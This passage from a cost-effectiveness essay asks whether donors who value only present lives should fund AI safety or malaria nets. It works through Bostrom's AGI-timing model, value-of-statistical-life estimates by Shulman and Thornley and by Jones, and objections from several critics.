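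Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for "swift to harbor" depends heavily on the harm from waiting, which his death rate exaggerates. It also assumes that researchers learn much more from a finished AGI than from the systems before it, and that someone can enforce the pause once it exists. Bostrom says the models don't support any particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

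Many critics reject the premise that only people now alive count. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objects that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answers that he wouldn't endorse the premise all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also expects concern for ageing parents, which favours developing advanced AI sooner, to roughly balance concern for children, which favours waiting.

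Another critic, habryka, compares the view to being willing to kill others to avoid one's own death. He argues that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent, given present circumstances. These objections are to the present-only view itself, so they may persuade a donor to give it up, but they don't help a donor who still holds it decide what to fund.

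A more useful reply is to test how much life expectancy people would lose by waiting longer. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best delay of eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up 10% of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live 1,008 years. The same sacrifice allows a delay of at least four years for every combination of risk and progress that the reader tested. So even in Bostrom's model, someone who doubts the inputs can allow for a long delay, because waiting several years too long would take little from people now alive compared with what they stand to gain.

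Other commenters question the gains. The model has only two outcomes, death and a long life, but the user cousin_it points out that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A donor who counts only people alive now should still care about that, because it would happen to those people. The possibility would lower the risk the donor should accept, though nobody in the discussion estimates how likely it is.

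The longest lives might also go mostly to the rich. If one person in ten lived another 1,400 years and the rest lived another 40, the average would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Children in the countries where GiveWell buys nets would have good reason to doubt that they would be in the tenth that gained.

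Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. In Bostrom's model, effective anti-ageing treatments would justify much longer delays in developing it. A critic objects that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he analyses the pace of safety work in detail. Bostrom answers that longevity medicine has progressed slowly, and that less advanced AI might speed it up, which is another reason to pause as late as possible. The prospect of better medicine is therefore a reason to favour delay mainly for donors who think ordinary research could soon slow ageing.

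Another criticism of the 97% limit, which Bostrom notes, is that the simple model would justify killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% very long lives, because the risk can stand for the share of people killed. He replies that the model is meant to show only what raises average life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology develop, even if the numbers are the same. A donor who finds the lottery monstrous probably shouldn't use average life-years to decide how much risk to accept.

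### Safer AI or later AI?

If only people alive now count, research that lowers the risk without changing the launch date is good on any of these models. If life expectancy after a successful launch is 1,400 years, each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive.

Whether delaying AI helps depends on how fast safety work lowers the risk during the delay. Suppose AI is ready to launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 1.2 million people die each week, so a week's delay deprives them of a 90% chance of another 1,400 years each, or 1.5 billion expected life-years in total. If safety work lowers the risk from 10% to 9% over a year, a week of it removes about 0.02 percentage points of risk and saves 2.2 billion expected life-years, so the delay is worthwhile. If safety work lowers the risk half as fast, the week saves 1.1 billion and the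 delay does more harm than good.

We estimated earlier that delaying a possible catastrophe by a week would save 12 million life-years, about as many as $1 billion spent on nets. That estimate ignored both the benefits of AI and the safety work done in the meantime, and either can be worth over a hundred times as many life-years if success brings 1,400-year lives. If there is only a 1% chance of lives that long, the expected loss from the week's delay falls to about 15 million life-years, close to the 12 million saved. A donor's view of a campaign to slow AI therefore depends on how likely they think radical life extension is, which the usual comparison with nets leaves out.

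The table gives a rough guide to what such a donor should think of different kinds of AI safety work.

| What the grant does | If AI would greatly extend lives | If lifespans stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Makes AI safer without delaying it | Good | Good |
| Wins a short pause for testing before launch | Good if testing removes enough risk | Good |
| Delays AI for decades | Usually bad, unless the risk is very high | Good, if AI has few other benefits |
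| Speeds AI up as a side effect | Depends on how much risk remains | Bad, unless AI's other benefits are large |

Bostrom lists over a dozen ways that a pause in AI development could backfire, even if it would help in theory. Development might move to a less careful country or into secret military programmes, or computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A short pause could also become permanent. He prefers that a leading company use some of its head start to pause, because such a pause ends when competitors catch up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. A donor who wants a pause for testing should therefore consider how it would start and end as well as how long it would last.

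Safety research can also change when developers choose to launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a developer would hold back at a 30% risk of killing everyone but launches once research has lowered it to 15%. The research has halved the danger of launching but raised the chance that this developer kills everyone from zero to 15%. A donor who helped fund the research might welcome the launch if they expect it to bring centuries of extra life, but not if they expect ordinary lifespans.

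## Why can AI safety pass a government's cost-benefit test and still lose to malaria nets?

The US government will spend millions of dollars to prevent the death of one American, while a donor who can give anywhere can save a child for about $5,000. A programme that saves lives for $1 million each is therefore a good buy for the government and a very poor one for the donor. Some economists and philosophers use the government's test to argue for much more spending on AI safety. They leave out future generations, as this comparison does, but they don't ask whether the money would save more people if spent on malaria nets.

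### The value of a statistical life

Economists judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost by starting with what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, or VSL.

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing choices such as buying smoke alarms and bicycle helmets or taking dangerous jobs for higher wages. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for another $1,180 a year,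 the VSL is $11.8 million. That was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2021), updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025.

Even a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7 million is 1,400 times the $5,000 it costs to save a life with nets. The gap is large partly because the VSL is the most people would pay to save a life, while the $5,000 is what saving one costs. Similarly, a parent might be willing to pay $50,000 for a medicine that the pharmacy sells for $10.

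The VSL also rises with income. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that income per person and estimates of the VSL are both about half as high in Europe as in America. A poor Congolese family couldn't pay $1,000 for a slightly smaller risk of death, however much they wanted to live.

In the discussion under Impatient_Longtermist's post, a commenter objects to using a $10 million value of a statistical life to justify AI safety when GiveWell's charities save lives 2,000 times more cheaply. The comparison is slightly unfair, because $10 million is the most a government should pay to save a life, and AI safety might cost far less. But the commenter is right that a programme can cost less than that per life saved and still save far fewer people than nets would for the same money.

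### A $400 billion package for Americans

Shulman and Thornley apply the test to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 5% for nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI disasters. Together these imply a chance of about 17% that at least one occurs, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

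The 1.85% is probably too high on Ord's figures. Shulman and Thornley treat his entire 10% for AI as the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, but it is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, which most people might survive.

They then list measures the US government could take over the next decade.

| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, at the level of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176 billion |
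| A national network that looks for new pathogens in water and wastewater | $122 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Lower nuclear risk, for example by taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | about $320 billion |

To be safe, they assume the package costs $400 billion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They defend the 0.1 by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that all fit our present evidence, and they claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. The reduction is only about 5% of their estimate of the decade's risk, but it is a judgement they have no data to test.

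They assume that a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, Americans included. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

**330 million × 0.055% = 181,500 American lives**

At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Government analysts give later benefits less weight, and discounting by 7% a year for ten years cuts the value to $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the package passes the test even if nobody else counts.

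Shulman and Thornley used the lowest value of a statistical life (VSL) in the official range and the highest discount rate. They also assumed that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. With their best guess of a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, about 20 times the cost.

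The result is much closer if the government values lives as American health economists often do. They commonly cite a limit of $50,000 per QALY, a year of life in good health. Shulman and Thornley argue that this figure is outdated and should exceed $100,000 once adjusted for inflation and economic growth. At $100,000, a 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000 it is worth half as much, so the package would have to lower the risk by about 0.2 points to pass.

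### The same lives counted worldwide

The government's test counts 181,500 Americans, but a catastrophe that killed five billion people would mostly kill foreigners. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation:

**$400 billion / (5 billion × 0.1%) = $80,000 per life**

With a reduction of 0.5 points, the cost per life saved is $16,000. Shulman and Thornley don't make this calculation because they are advising a government. For a donor, saving a life through the package costs between three and 16 times as much as saving one with nets. If the share of the benefit going to people already alive is also 80% worldwide, both costs rise by another quarter.

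To match malaria nets at $5,000 per life saved, the package would have to lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points, nearly all of the estimated 1.85% risk for the decade.

But nobody could spend $400 billion on nets at that price, because malaria kills about six million people a decade. The package would save an expected five million to 25 million people, so someone who controlled $400 billion might save more people with it than by ending malaria. Nets still save more people per dollar for the next few hundred million dollars, and that is the comparison that matters to ordinary donors.

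The $80,000 figure also leaves out every benefit except preventing deaths in the very worst catastrophes. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, so if they achieve that reduction, they pay for themselves even without preventing a larger disaster.

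AI accounts for at most $10 billion, about 3% of the listed costs, so we can learn very little about AI safety from the average for the package. The result for AI safety depends on how much of the reduction in risk comes from the AI measures. Shulman and Thornley don't divide the reduction among the measures, so the next table shows three possibilities.

| Share of the risk reduction that comes from AI measures | Cost per life if the package removes 0.1 points | If it removes 0.5 points |
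|---|---|---|
| 3%, the same as AI's share of the costs | $64,000 | $12,800 |
| 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 56%, the same as AI's share of Ord's risks | $3,600 | $720 |

AI safety matches malaria nets if it provides 40% of the smaller reduction or 8% of the larger one, which is 0.5 points. Someone who accepts the larger figure could easily believe that AI safety provides 8% of it, but that belief would rest on the same sort of guess as every other estimate of AI safety.

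The $10 billion also looks small now, because philanthropic funders alone would spend that much in under six years at the rate they expect for 2026.

### How much would a selfish society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers a society whose members care only about themselves. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by staying at home. His point is that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a fairly small risk of death; he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

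The value of a statistical life (VSL) leads to a similar answer. Someone who values their life at $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next 20 years, they could spread the payment over that time, at about 5% of GDP a year.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and money may remove only a little of it. Jones therefore multiplies three numbers. He assumes that if everyone spends 1% more on safety, the risk falls by one ten-thousandth of itself, an effectiveness of 0.01. He takes a risk of 1%, and he values a life at 180 times what an average American consumes in a year:

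**0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

That suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP. In slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones used a risk ten times smaller and an effectiveness ten times greater, which also gives 1.8%. Neither pair of numbers is based on evidence about safety spending, and Jones ends the slides by asking what evidence there is.

His full model assumes that AI has one chance to kill everyone, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. One year's GDP removes half of that removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left of it, and so on. He values a life at $7.5 million when the danger arrives, because people will have fewer years left by then.

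Jones then works out when the best amount to spend is zero. This happens if

**ξ × T × W < 1**

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In his baseline ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so their product is 3 and society should spend something. If the total risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and society should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

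The table gives the best spending in his baseline and when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
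| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth half as much | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

When AI safety spending is more effective, the best amount to spend isn't always higher. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk, society can stop sooner because little of that risk is left.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that money can remove from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Every value within a range was equally likely.

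| Version of the simulation | Average best spending | Runs that favour at least 1% of GDP | Runs that favour zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 8.1% of GDP | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| With some concern for one future generation | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Selfish, with a risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

This is the basis for the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified. For the United States, that means over $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones. That amount is nearly 170 times what philanthropic funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

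### Does the recommended spending pay for itself?

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so a selfish person would refuse to pay.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model measures income and spending in ten-year blocks, but it values a life at 180 of those blocks instead of 180 single years, which makes a life worth about $100 million. If the units match, T drops out of the condition for zero spending, and the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3. The best amount to spend is then zero, and the risk would have to be two or three times as high to justify any spending. By a rough calculation, more than four in five of the selfish simulations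 would favour zero, instead of one in three.

The abstract of Jones's published chapter still says that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. The 1.8% calculation has a similar problem if the spending continues for ten years, and the figure would fall to about 0.2% of GDP, or some $55 billion a year.

Large public spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than Jones's baseline assumes. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion. If each American life saved is valued at $10 million, that spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. In Jones's baseline, it lowers the risk by only 0.03 points. Someone who starts from a 10% risk, the median in the latest survey of AI researchers, might well think a 0.09-point reduction is achievable.

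The model is a poor guide to smaller budgets because it assumes that the first billion dollars does barely more good than the thousandth billion. In the baseline, $1 billion removes about 0.001 basis points of risk, a tenth of the figure implied by Lewis, the most pessimistic published estimate for donors. If early research is several times as effective as the baseline assumes, the government should pay for it, even if spending hundreds of billions would be a waste.

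A commenter under Impatient_Longtermist's post worries that spending $100 billion a year on AI safety could leave people worse off than spending nothing. People in the field already accuse one another of raising the risk, and that much money would fund many badly chosen projects. The model excludes this possibility because it assumes that spending never does harm.

### Objections from other economists

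Chevalier finds it hard to dispute that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that the value of a statistical life (VSL) shows how much people will pay for that reduction. VSL estimates come from small risks to individuals, such as car accidents. The model assumes that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, but governments may act quite differently when facing extinction.

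She tests this with asteroids. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion on defence against them and permanently halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years that saves about 4,100 Americans in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. She treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill every American, so the true cost per life is probably higher. Counting only the larger asteroids raises it to about $1.2 million, still far below any official VSL.

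Americans don't seem to dislike asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey, only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Chevalier suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths it would cause, or may struggle to judge very small risks. If the second explanation is right, low spending is a mistake and doesn't show what people want. Judging whether a government spends enough on AI safety would be even harder, because experts disagree about how large the danger is.

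Asteroid defence also passes the government's test but loses to malaria nets. If the larger asteroids would kill everyone, the $3 billion saves lives worldwide for about $53,000 each.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised other problems when he discussed the paper at the July meeting. He points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that during the pandemic people could see both the deaths and the cost of preventing them. With AI, it is much less clear what the money would buy. He also lists biases that may affect surveys of AI researchers, but these matter less for the baseline because its 1% is well below the surveys' medians.

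His most useful objection is that safety spending may be hard to separate from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how companies build AI. A rule that delays a new model by a year also delays its benefits by a year, a loss that no safety budget includes.

Economists who study the pace of AI disagree widely about how much extinction risk its benefits could justify. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, finds that society should build transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%, even if AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. In earlier work, Jones found that people might accept a 33% risk in return for 10% growth if extra income stays valuable as they get richer. If its value falls faster, they should accept 2% or less, because a long life matters more to them than extra consumption.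 But if AI also halved death rates, even these more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%.

Lashkari also asks what happens if people dislike unknown odds, and if they learn more about the danger over time. In the model, the government decides once for the whole decade. A real government could spend $5 billion, see which research works, and then decide whether to spend $50 billion. Being able to change course strengthens the case for starting, though it weakens the case for committing to 1% of GDP now.

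### Public money and private donations

Lowering the chance of extinction by one basis point saves 34,000 of 340 million Americans in expectation. At $10 million a life, that is worth $340 billion. Before discounting, $1 billion of AI safety spending therefore passes the US government's test if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 basis points. To match nets at $5,000 a life, it has to lower the risk by 0.25 basis points, about 85 times as much.

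Several of the published estimates lie between the two.

| Estimate | Basis points removed per $1 billion | Passes the US test? | Matches nets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 0.001 | No | No |
| Lewis, all causes of extinction | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| Shulman and Thornley, whole package, 0.1 points | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Shulman and Thornley, whole package, 0.5 points | 0.125 | Yes | No |
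| Wiblin's guess, at 2026 spending | 0.26 | Yes | Just |
| Lifland | 3.3 | Yes | Yes |

The package covers catastrophes that kill five billion people rather than everyone. This raises the thresholds to about 0.005 and 0.4 but doesn't change the answers.

Smaller countries need a much larger reduction in risk to justify the same spending. In a rich country with five million people and the same VSL, each $1 billion would have to lower the risk by 0.2 basis points, nearly the reduction needed to match malaria nets, because almost everyone saved would be foreign. Such a country has good reason to let the United States pay. Chevalier fears that some countries might even speed up their own AI development while others hold back. Shulman and Thornley point out that countries could instead share the cost. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points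 is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that split the bill would all gain.

Nets do badly on the government's test for the same reason. If only American lives count, spending $5,000 on nets to save a child's life in the Congo has no measured benefit. If the government valued that child's life at even a thousandth of the American VSL, the nets would pass. Governments do sometimes count foreigners. The Biden administration included harm to people abroad when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

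A government may not act on a policy that passes a cost-benefit test, and it may stop using the test. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a monetary value on the lives that new clean air rules save. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency said that its old method made its estimates look more certain than they were, and that it would look for alternatives. An agency could object to valuing deaths from AI on the same grounds, with much more justification.

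In a later extension of the selfish model, people divide their income between themselves, foreign aid that saves lives now, and AI safety. Aid budgets show that countries will pay something to save strangers, and AI safety would protect those strangers too. Including this modest concern for others raises the recommended spending on AI safety from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%, though the 1.8% starting figure seems too high.

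The extension also covers people who already give a lot to save strangers. For them, the model reduces to funding whatever saves the most lives per dollar. A donor who can give anywhere is in the same position, so neither the value of a statistical life nor the share of GDP helps them choose. They still need to know how much risk the next dollar removes, a figure these models assume.

Donors can also pay for campaigns that persuade a government to spend on AI safety. If the $400 billion package saves lives at $80,000 each, $1 of campaigning matches $1 of nets when it leads to $16 of extra public spending on average. At $16,000 a life, it needs to lead to only a little over $3. This treats the public money as free, which is roughly fair if taxpayers would otherwise have spent it on themselves. If the government took the money from its foreign aid budget instead, the campaign could cause more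 deaths than it prevented.

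## Should donors who count only people alive now fund AI safety?

In 2022 several effective altruists proposed introducing newcomers to existential risk without mentioning future generations, because the danger to people alive now seemed reason enough to act. Others replied that society should probably do more about the danger, but that this didn't show a donor should choose AI safety over malaria nets.

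### The danger to people alive now

The writer Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that people can fear AI without having any view about the year 30,000. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If the forecast is right, AI might kill people who are now under 50, along with everyone they know. Alexander thinks longtermists and thoughtful short-termists sometimes reach different conclusions, but that these differences rarely affect what they do.

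Neel Nanda had made a similar argument two months earlier, in *Post 45* (Nanda 2022). He works on AI safety, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and thinks his disagreements with longtermists hardly affect his choices. He thinks a 1% chance that AI causes extinction within his lifetime is enough to justify working on the problem. His own estimate was 10–20%, close to the "at least 10%" he gave Palisade more recently. He compares the work to making bridges and planes safe, which people want even when an accident is unlikely.

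Neither argument shows that AI safety is the best use of the next dollar. At a 1% risk, $1 billion of safety work would have to remove 1/400 of that risk to match malaria nets. Nanda doesn't estimate how much the work removes, and he lists global poverty among the causes that a reasonable person could put first. A critic commented on the forum version of his post, *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, that it left out effective altruists with other priorities. Nanda called the criticism fair and explained that most people who write introductions to effective altruism are longtermists who already want to recruit people to work on existential risk.

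Alexander says a one in a million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives. He says saving that many people through GiveWell's charities would cost about $30 million, and that the same money could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk. A one in a million reduction for $30 million is 0.33 basis points per $1 billion, so he is claiming that additional spending would probably achieve much more than that. He gives no evidence for this. Lifland replied that Alexander's claim isn't obvious, because 0.33 is only about three times worse than the least demanding target of a proposed existential risk fund, a gap well within the error of such estimates. Wiblin's old guess, adjusted for 2026 spending, gives 0.26 basis points per $1 billion.

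The threat to "you and everyone you know" doesn't justify donating on selfish grounds. At the break-even rate, a gift of $1 million lowers the donor's own risk of death by 1 in 40 million. If the donor values their life at $10 million, that is worth 25 cents to them. Protecting a hundred friends and relatives as well is worth about $25. The gift makes sense only if the donor also cares about billions of strangers, and that concern is also a reason to save children from malaria.

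### Lifland's suspicion

Lifland finds it suspicious that the same cause should come first both for people who care about future generations as much as present ones and for people who don't care about future generations. He also thinks it is somewhat dishonest to recruit people with an argument about present lives if the recruiters' own argument relies on future lives.

If AI kills everyone, it will kill the eight billion people alive now and prevent all later births. According to Alexander, the existential risks that longtermists worry about mostly fall before 2100, and the average biosecurity project they fund is meant to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. It is therefore unsurprising that longtermists and donors who count only people alive now both worry about AI.

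It would be surprising if longtermists and donors who count only people alive now should both spend their next dollar on AI safety. Suppose three AI safety projects save present lives at $500, $4,000 and $40,000 each. A longtermist who thinks extinction is 100 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive would pay for all three. A donor who counts only people alive now would pay for just the first two. Once longtermists have funded those, only the third is left, and it saves far fewer present lives per dollar than bed nets. Lifland similarly said he would be very surprised if counting future people didn't lower the standard for a worthwhile grant.

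This argument is weaker if the large funders haven't yet paid for all the good projects. Coefficient Giving says it doesn't have enough staff to fund them all, so a well-informed donor may still find a project that saves lives for $500 each.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, replying to Alexander, doubted that near-termists and longtermists agree on what to do. Even if they do, he thought, the agreement could easily end as more money reached existential risk work, and much more has since arrived. MacAskill also worried that people recruited by an appeal to their own survival might decide that advanced AI would benefit them enough to justify the risk, and try to speed it up. Bostrom's models show how someone who counts only present lives could reach that conclusion.

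Alexander's own view depended partly on the future. He told Lifland that his longtermism comes down to a sense that extinction would be especially bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Another participant, who worked on existential risk, wrote that he probably wouldn't do that work if the future held only about ten times as many beings as are alive today. These are only two people, but both thought the danger to people alive now was very serious and still gave weight to something that a present-only donor leaves out.

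### DiGiovanni's doubts about tractability

In a June 2022 post in *antimonyanthony's Quick takes* (DiGiovanni 2020), a running thread of short posts, Anthony DiGiovanni objected to the new pitch. He thought it plausible that researchers and policy workers would together prevent extinction. But he hadn't seen a compelling estimate showing that an extra dollar or hour spent on AI safety could compete with GiveWell's charities if only near-term benefits count.

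Several such estimates now exist, but they rest on guesses about how much the work reduces the risk. In September 2025 the donor who started *Is there an AI safety GiveWell* was still looking for public estimates, such as one that $10 million for some organisation would lower extinction risk by 0.01–0.1%. The figures only illustrated the format he wanted, but taken literally, they would mean a risk reduction per dollar 400 to 4,000 times the break-even rate.

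DiGiovanni also pointed out that some longtermist work addresses problems that wouldn't harm anyone now alive, such as which values will shape the distant future. A donor who counts only people alive now may be paying for some of that work when they give to a broad AI fund. If it takes up a fifth of the fund's spending, saving a present life through the fund costs 25% more than through its other grants alone.

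DiGiovanni's doubts have since grown. In a later entry, he quotes Holden Karnofsky telling Wiblin how safety work can backfire. Research on controlling AI could give people a false sense of security, draw attention away from a better method, or help a small group use AI to seize power. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to say whether a given project helps or harms on average. A donor who counts only people alive now can set aside some of Karnofsky's other worries, such as humans staying in charge forever when AI might have made wiser choices, because they mostly concern the far future. A false sense of security still matters to that donor because it could lead to the deaths of people alive today.

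The usual reply is that choosing a number feels arbitrary only because people are bad at it, and that anyone who has to decide should still use their best guess. On that view, a project can be worth funding despite a large chance of harm, as in several of Duffy's scenarios. But a donor whose best guess of the value of AI safety work is only slightly above zero should still choose bed nets.

DiGiovanni is also drawn to the more modest idea that it can be right to help within a limited area, such as stopping to help a stranger in agony, even if nobody can work out all the consequences for the world. He thinks this requires good reason to expect a benefit within that area, and that proposals to prevent extinction don't meet this condition. Nets clearly meet it if the area is the health of people now alive. He would also want to consider large side effects on animals, which this comparison leaves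 out.

### Grilo and Todd

Vasco Grilo has given up on AI safety as a donor. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), he writes that 78% of his donations up to then had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports AI safety. He had since become more sceptical and preferred animal welfare, and he made the bet partly to have more money to give to that cause. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom. The bet runs until the end of 2027.

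Grilo's *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* is mainly a reply to longtermists. He argues that preventing extinction in the next few decades mostly makes slightly better futures more likely and hardly affects the chance of enormously valuable ones. Donors who ignore the far future can accept this without changing their priorities. He also expects AI to leave worthy successors if it wipes out humanity, but that wouldn't help the people it killed.

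A version of his point does apply to present lives. Grilo notes that a world where the last human dies in 2050 is slightly better than one where the last human dies in 2049. Safety work might likewise turn a disaster that kills everyone into one that kills nine people in ten. If a typical success saved only a tenth of the people now alive, AI safety would have to reduce extinction risk by 2.5 basis points per $1 billion to match nets, ten times the usual break-even rate.

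The same post uses the median of the standards Grilo collected for existential risk spending, which is 2.2 basis points of risk reduction per $1 billion, or about $580 per present life. Grants that met this standard would save lives almost nine times as cheaply as nets. But this is another standard for what donors should be willing to pay, and Grilo says that, as far as he knows, people always guess the reduction in risk directly.

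In a more recent online exchange, Grilo suggested using benefits over the next few decades as a guide to total benefits, and thought this favoured global health over preventing global catastrophes. The other person replied that donors can rely on judgement without a model, just as people can put J. D. Vance's chance of becoming the next president at about 30%. Grilo answered that informed people disagree far more about the chance of human extinction from AI than about Vance's chance. That disagreement is a good reason to distrust a single person's guess, but it doesn't show that the low guesses are right.

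Todd thinks reducing existential risk could be the top cause even if only present lives count, but diminishing returns make this unclear. He thinks it becomes the top priority for someone who gives future generations moderate weight, perhaps 10 to 100 times that of the present one. Another participant in the discussion thought it was probably wrong to tell near-termists to donate to reducing existential risk.

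### Priority for the worst off

Malaria nets go to some of the poorest families in the world, while preventing extinction would save rich and poor alike. A donor might therefore prefer nets even if they saved somewhat fewer people. Suppose the donor gives each person in the poorest tenth of humanity three times the weight of anyone else. Each life saved by nets then counts as 3, and the average life saved by preventing extinction counts as 1.2, since a tenth of those saved are also among the poorest. The break-even for AI safety rises from 0.25 to about 0.63 basis points per $1 billion.

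Giving extra weight to the poor, however much, can't raise the break-even above 2.5 basis points, because the poorest tenth would die in the catastrophe too. The extra weight can therefore settle a close comparison, but AI safety would still be the better choice at Lifland's figure of 3.3 basis points.

Another kind of fairness makes a larger difference. Some people judge a gift by how much it helps the person who gains most from it, rather than by adding up small benefits. In Nigeria, about $20 buys a bed net for a child and lowers that child's risk of dying by about 0.45 percentage points, if the child would otherwise sleep without one. At the break-even rate, it would take $180 billion of AI safety funding to lower the same child's risk by as much. A donor who thinks the child's claim outweighs tiny benefits to billions of others should choose nets.

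But this way of comparing gifts can lead donors to save fewer lives. If $1 billion lowered everyone's risk of dying by 0.025 percentage points, it would save two million people in expectation, compared with 200,000 through bed nets. People who didn't know whether they would be born in Nigeria or Norway would probably choose the option expected to save two million. It is hard to see why small benefits to so many people should count for nothing.

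### Being sure of helping someone

A $5,000 gift for nets saves one life on average. If the deaths it averts are independent, the gift has about a 63% chance of saving at least one person, and a $50,000 gift is almost certain to save someone. At the break-even rate, where AI safety saves as many lives per dollar on average as nets, a $5,000 gift to AI safety has a 1 in 8 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

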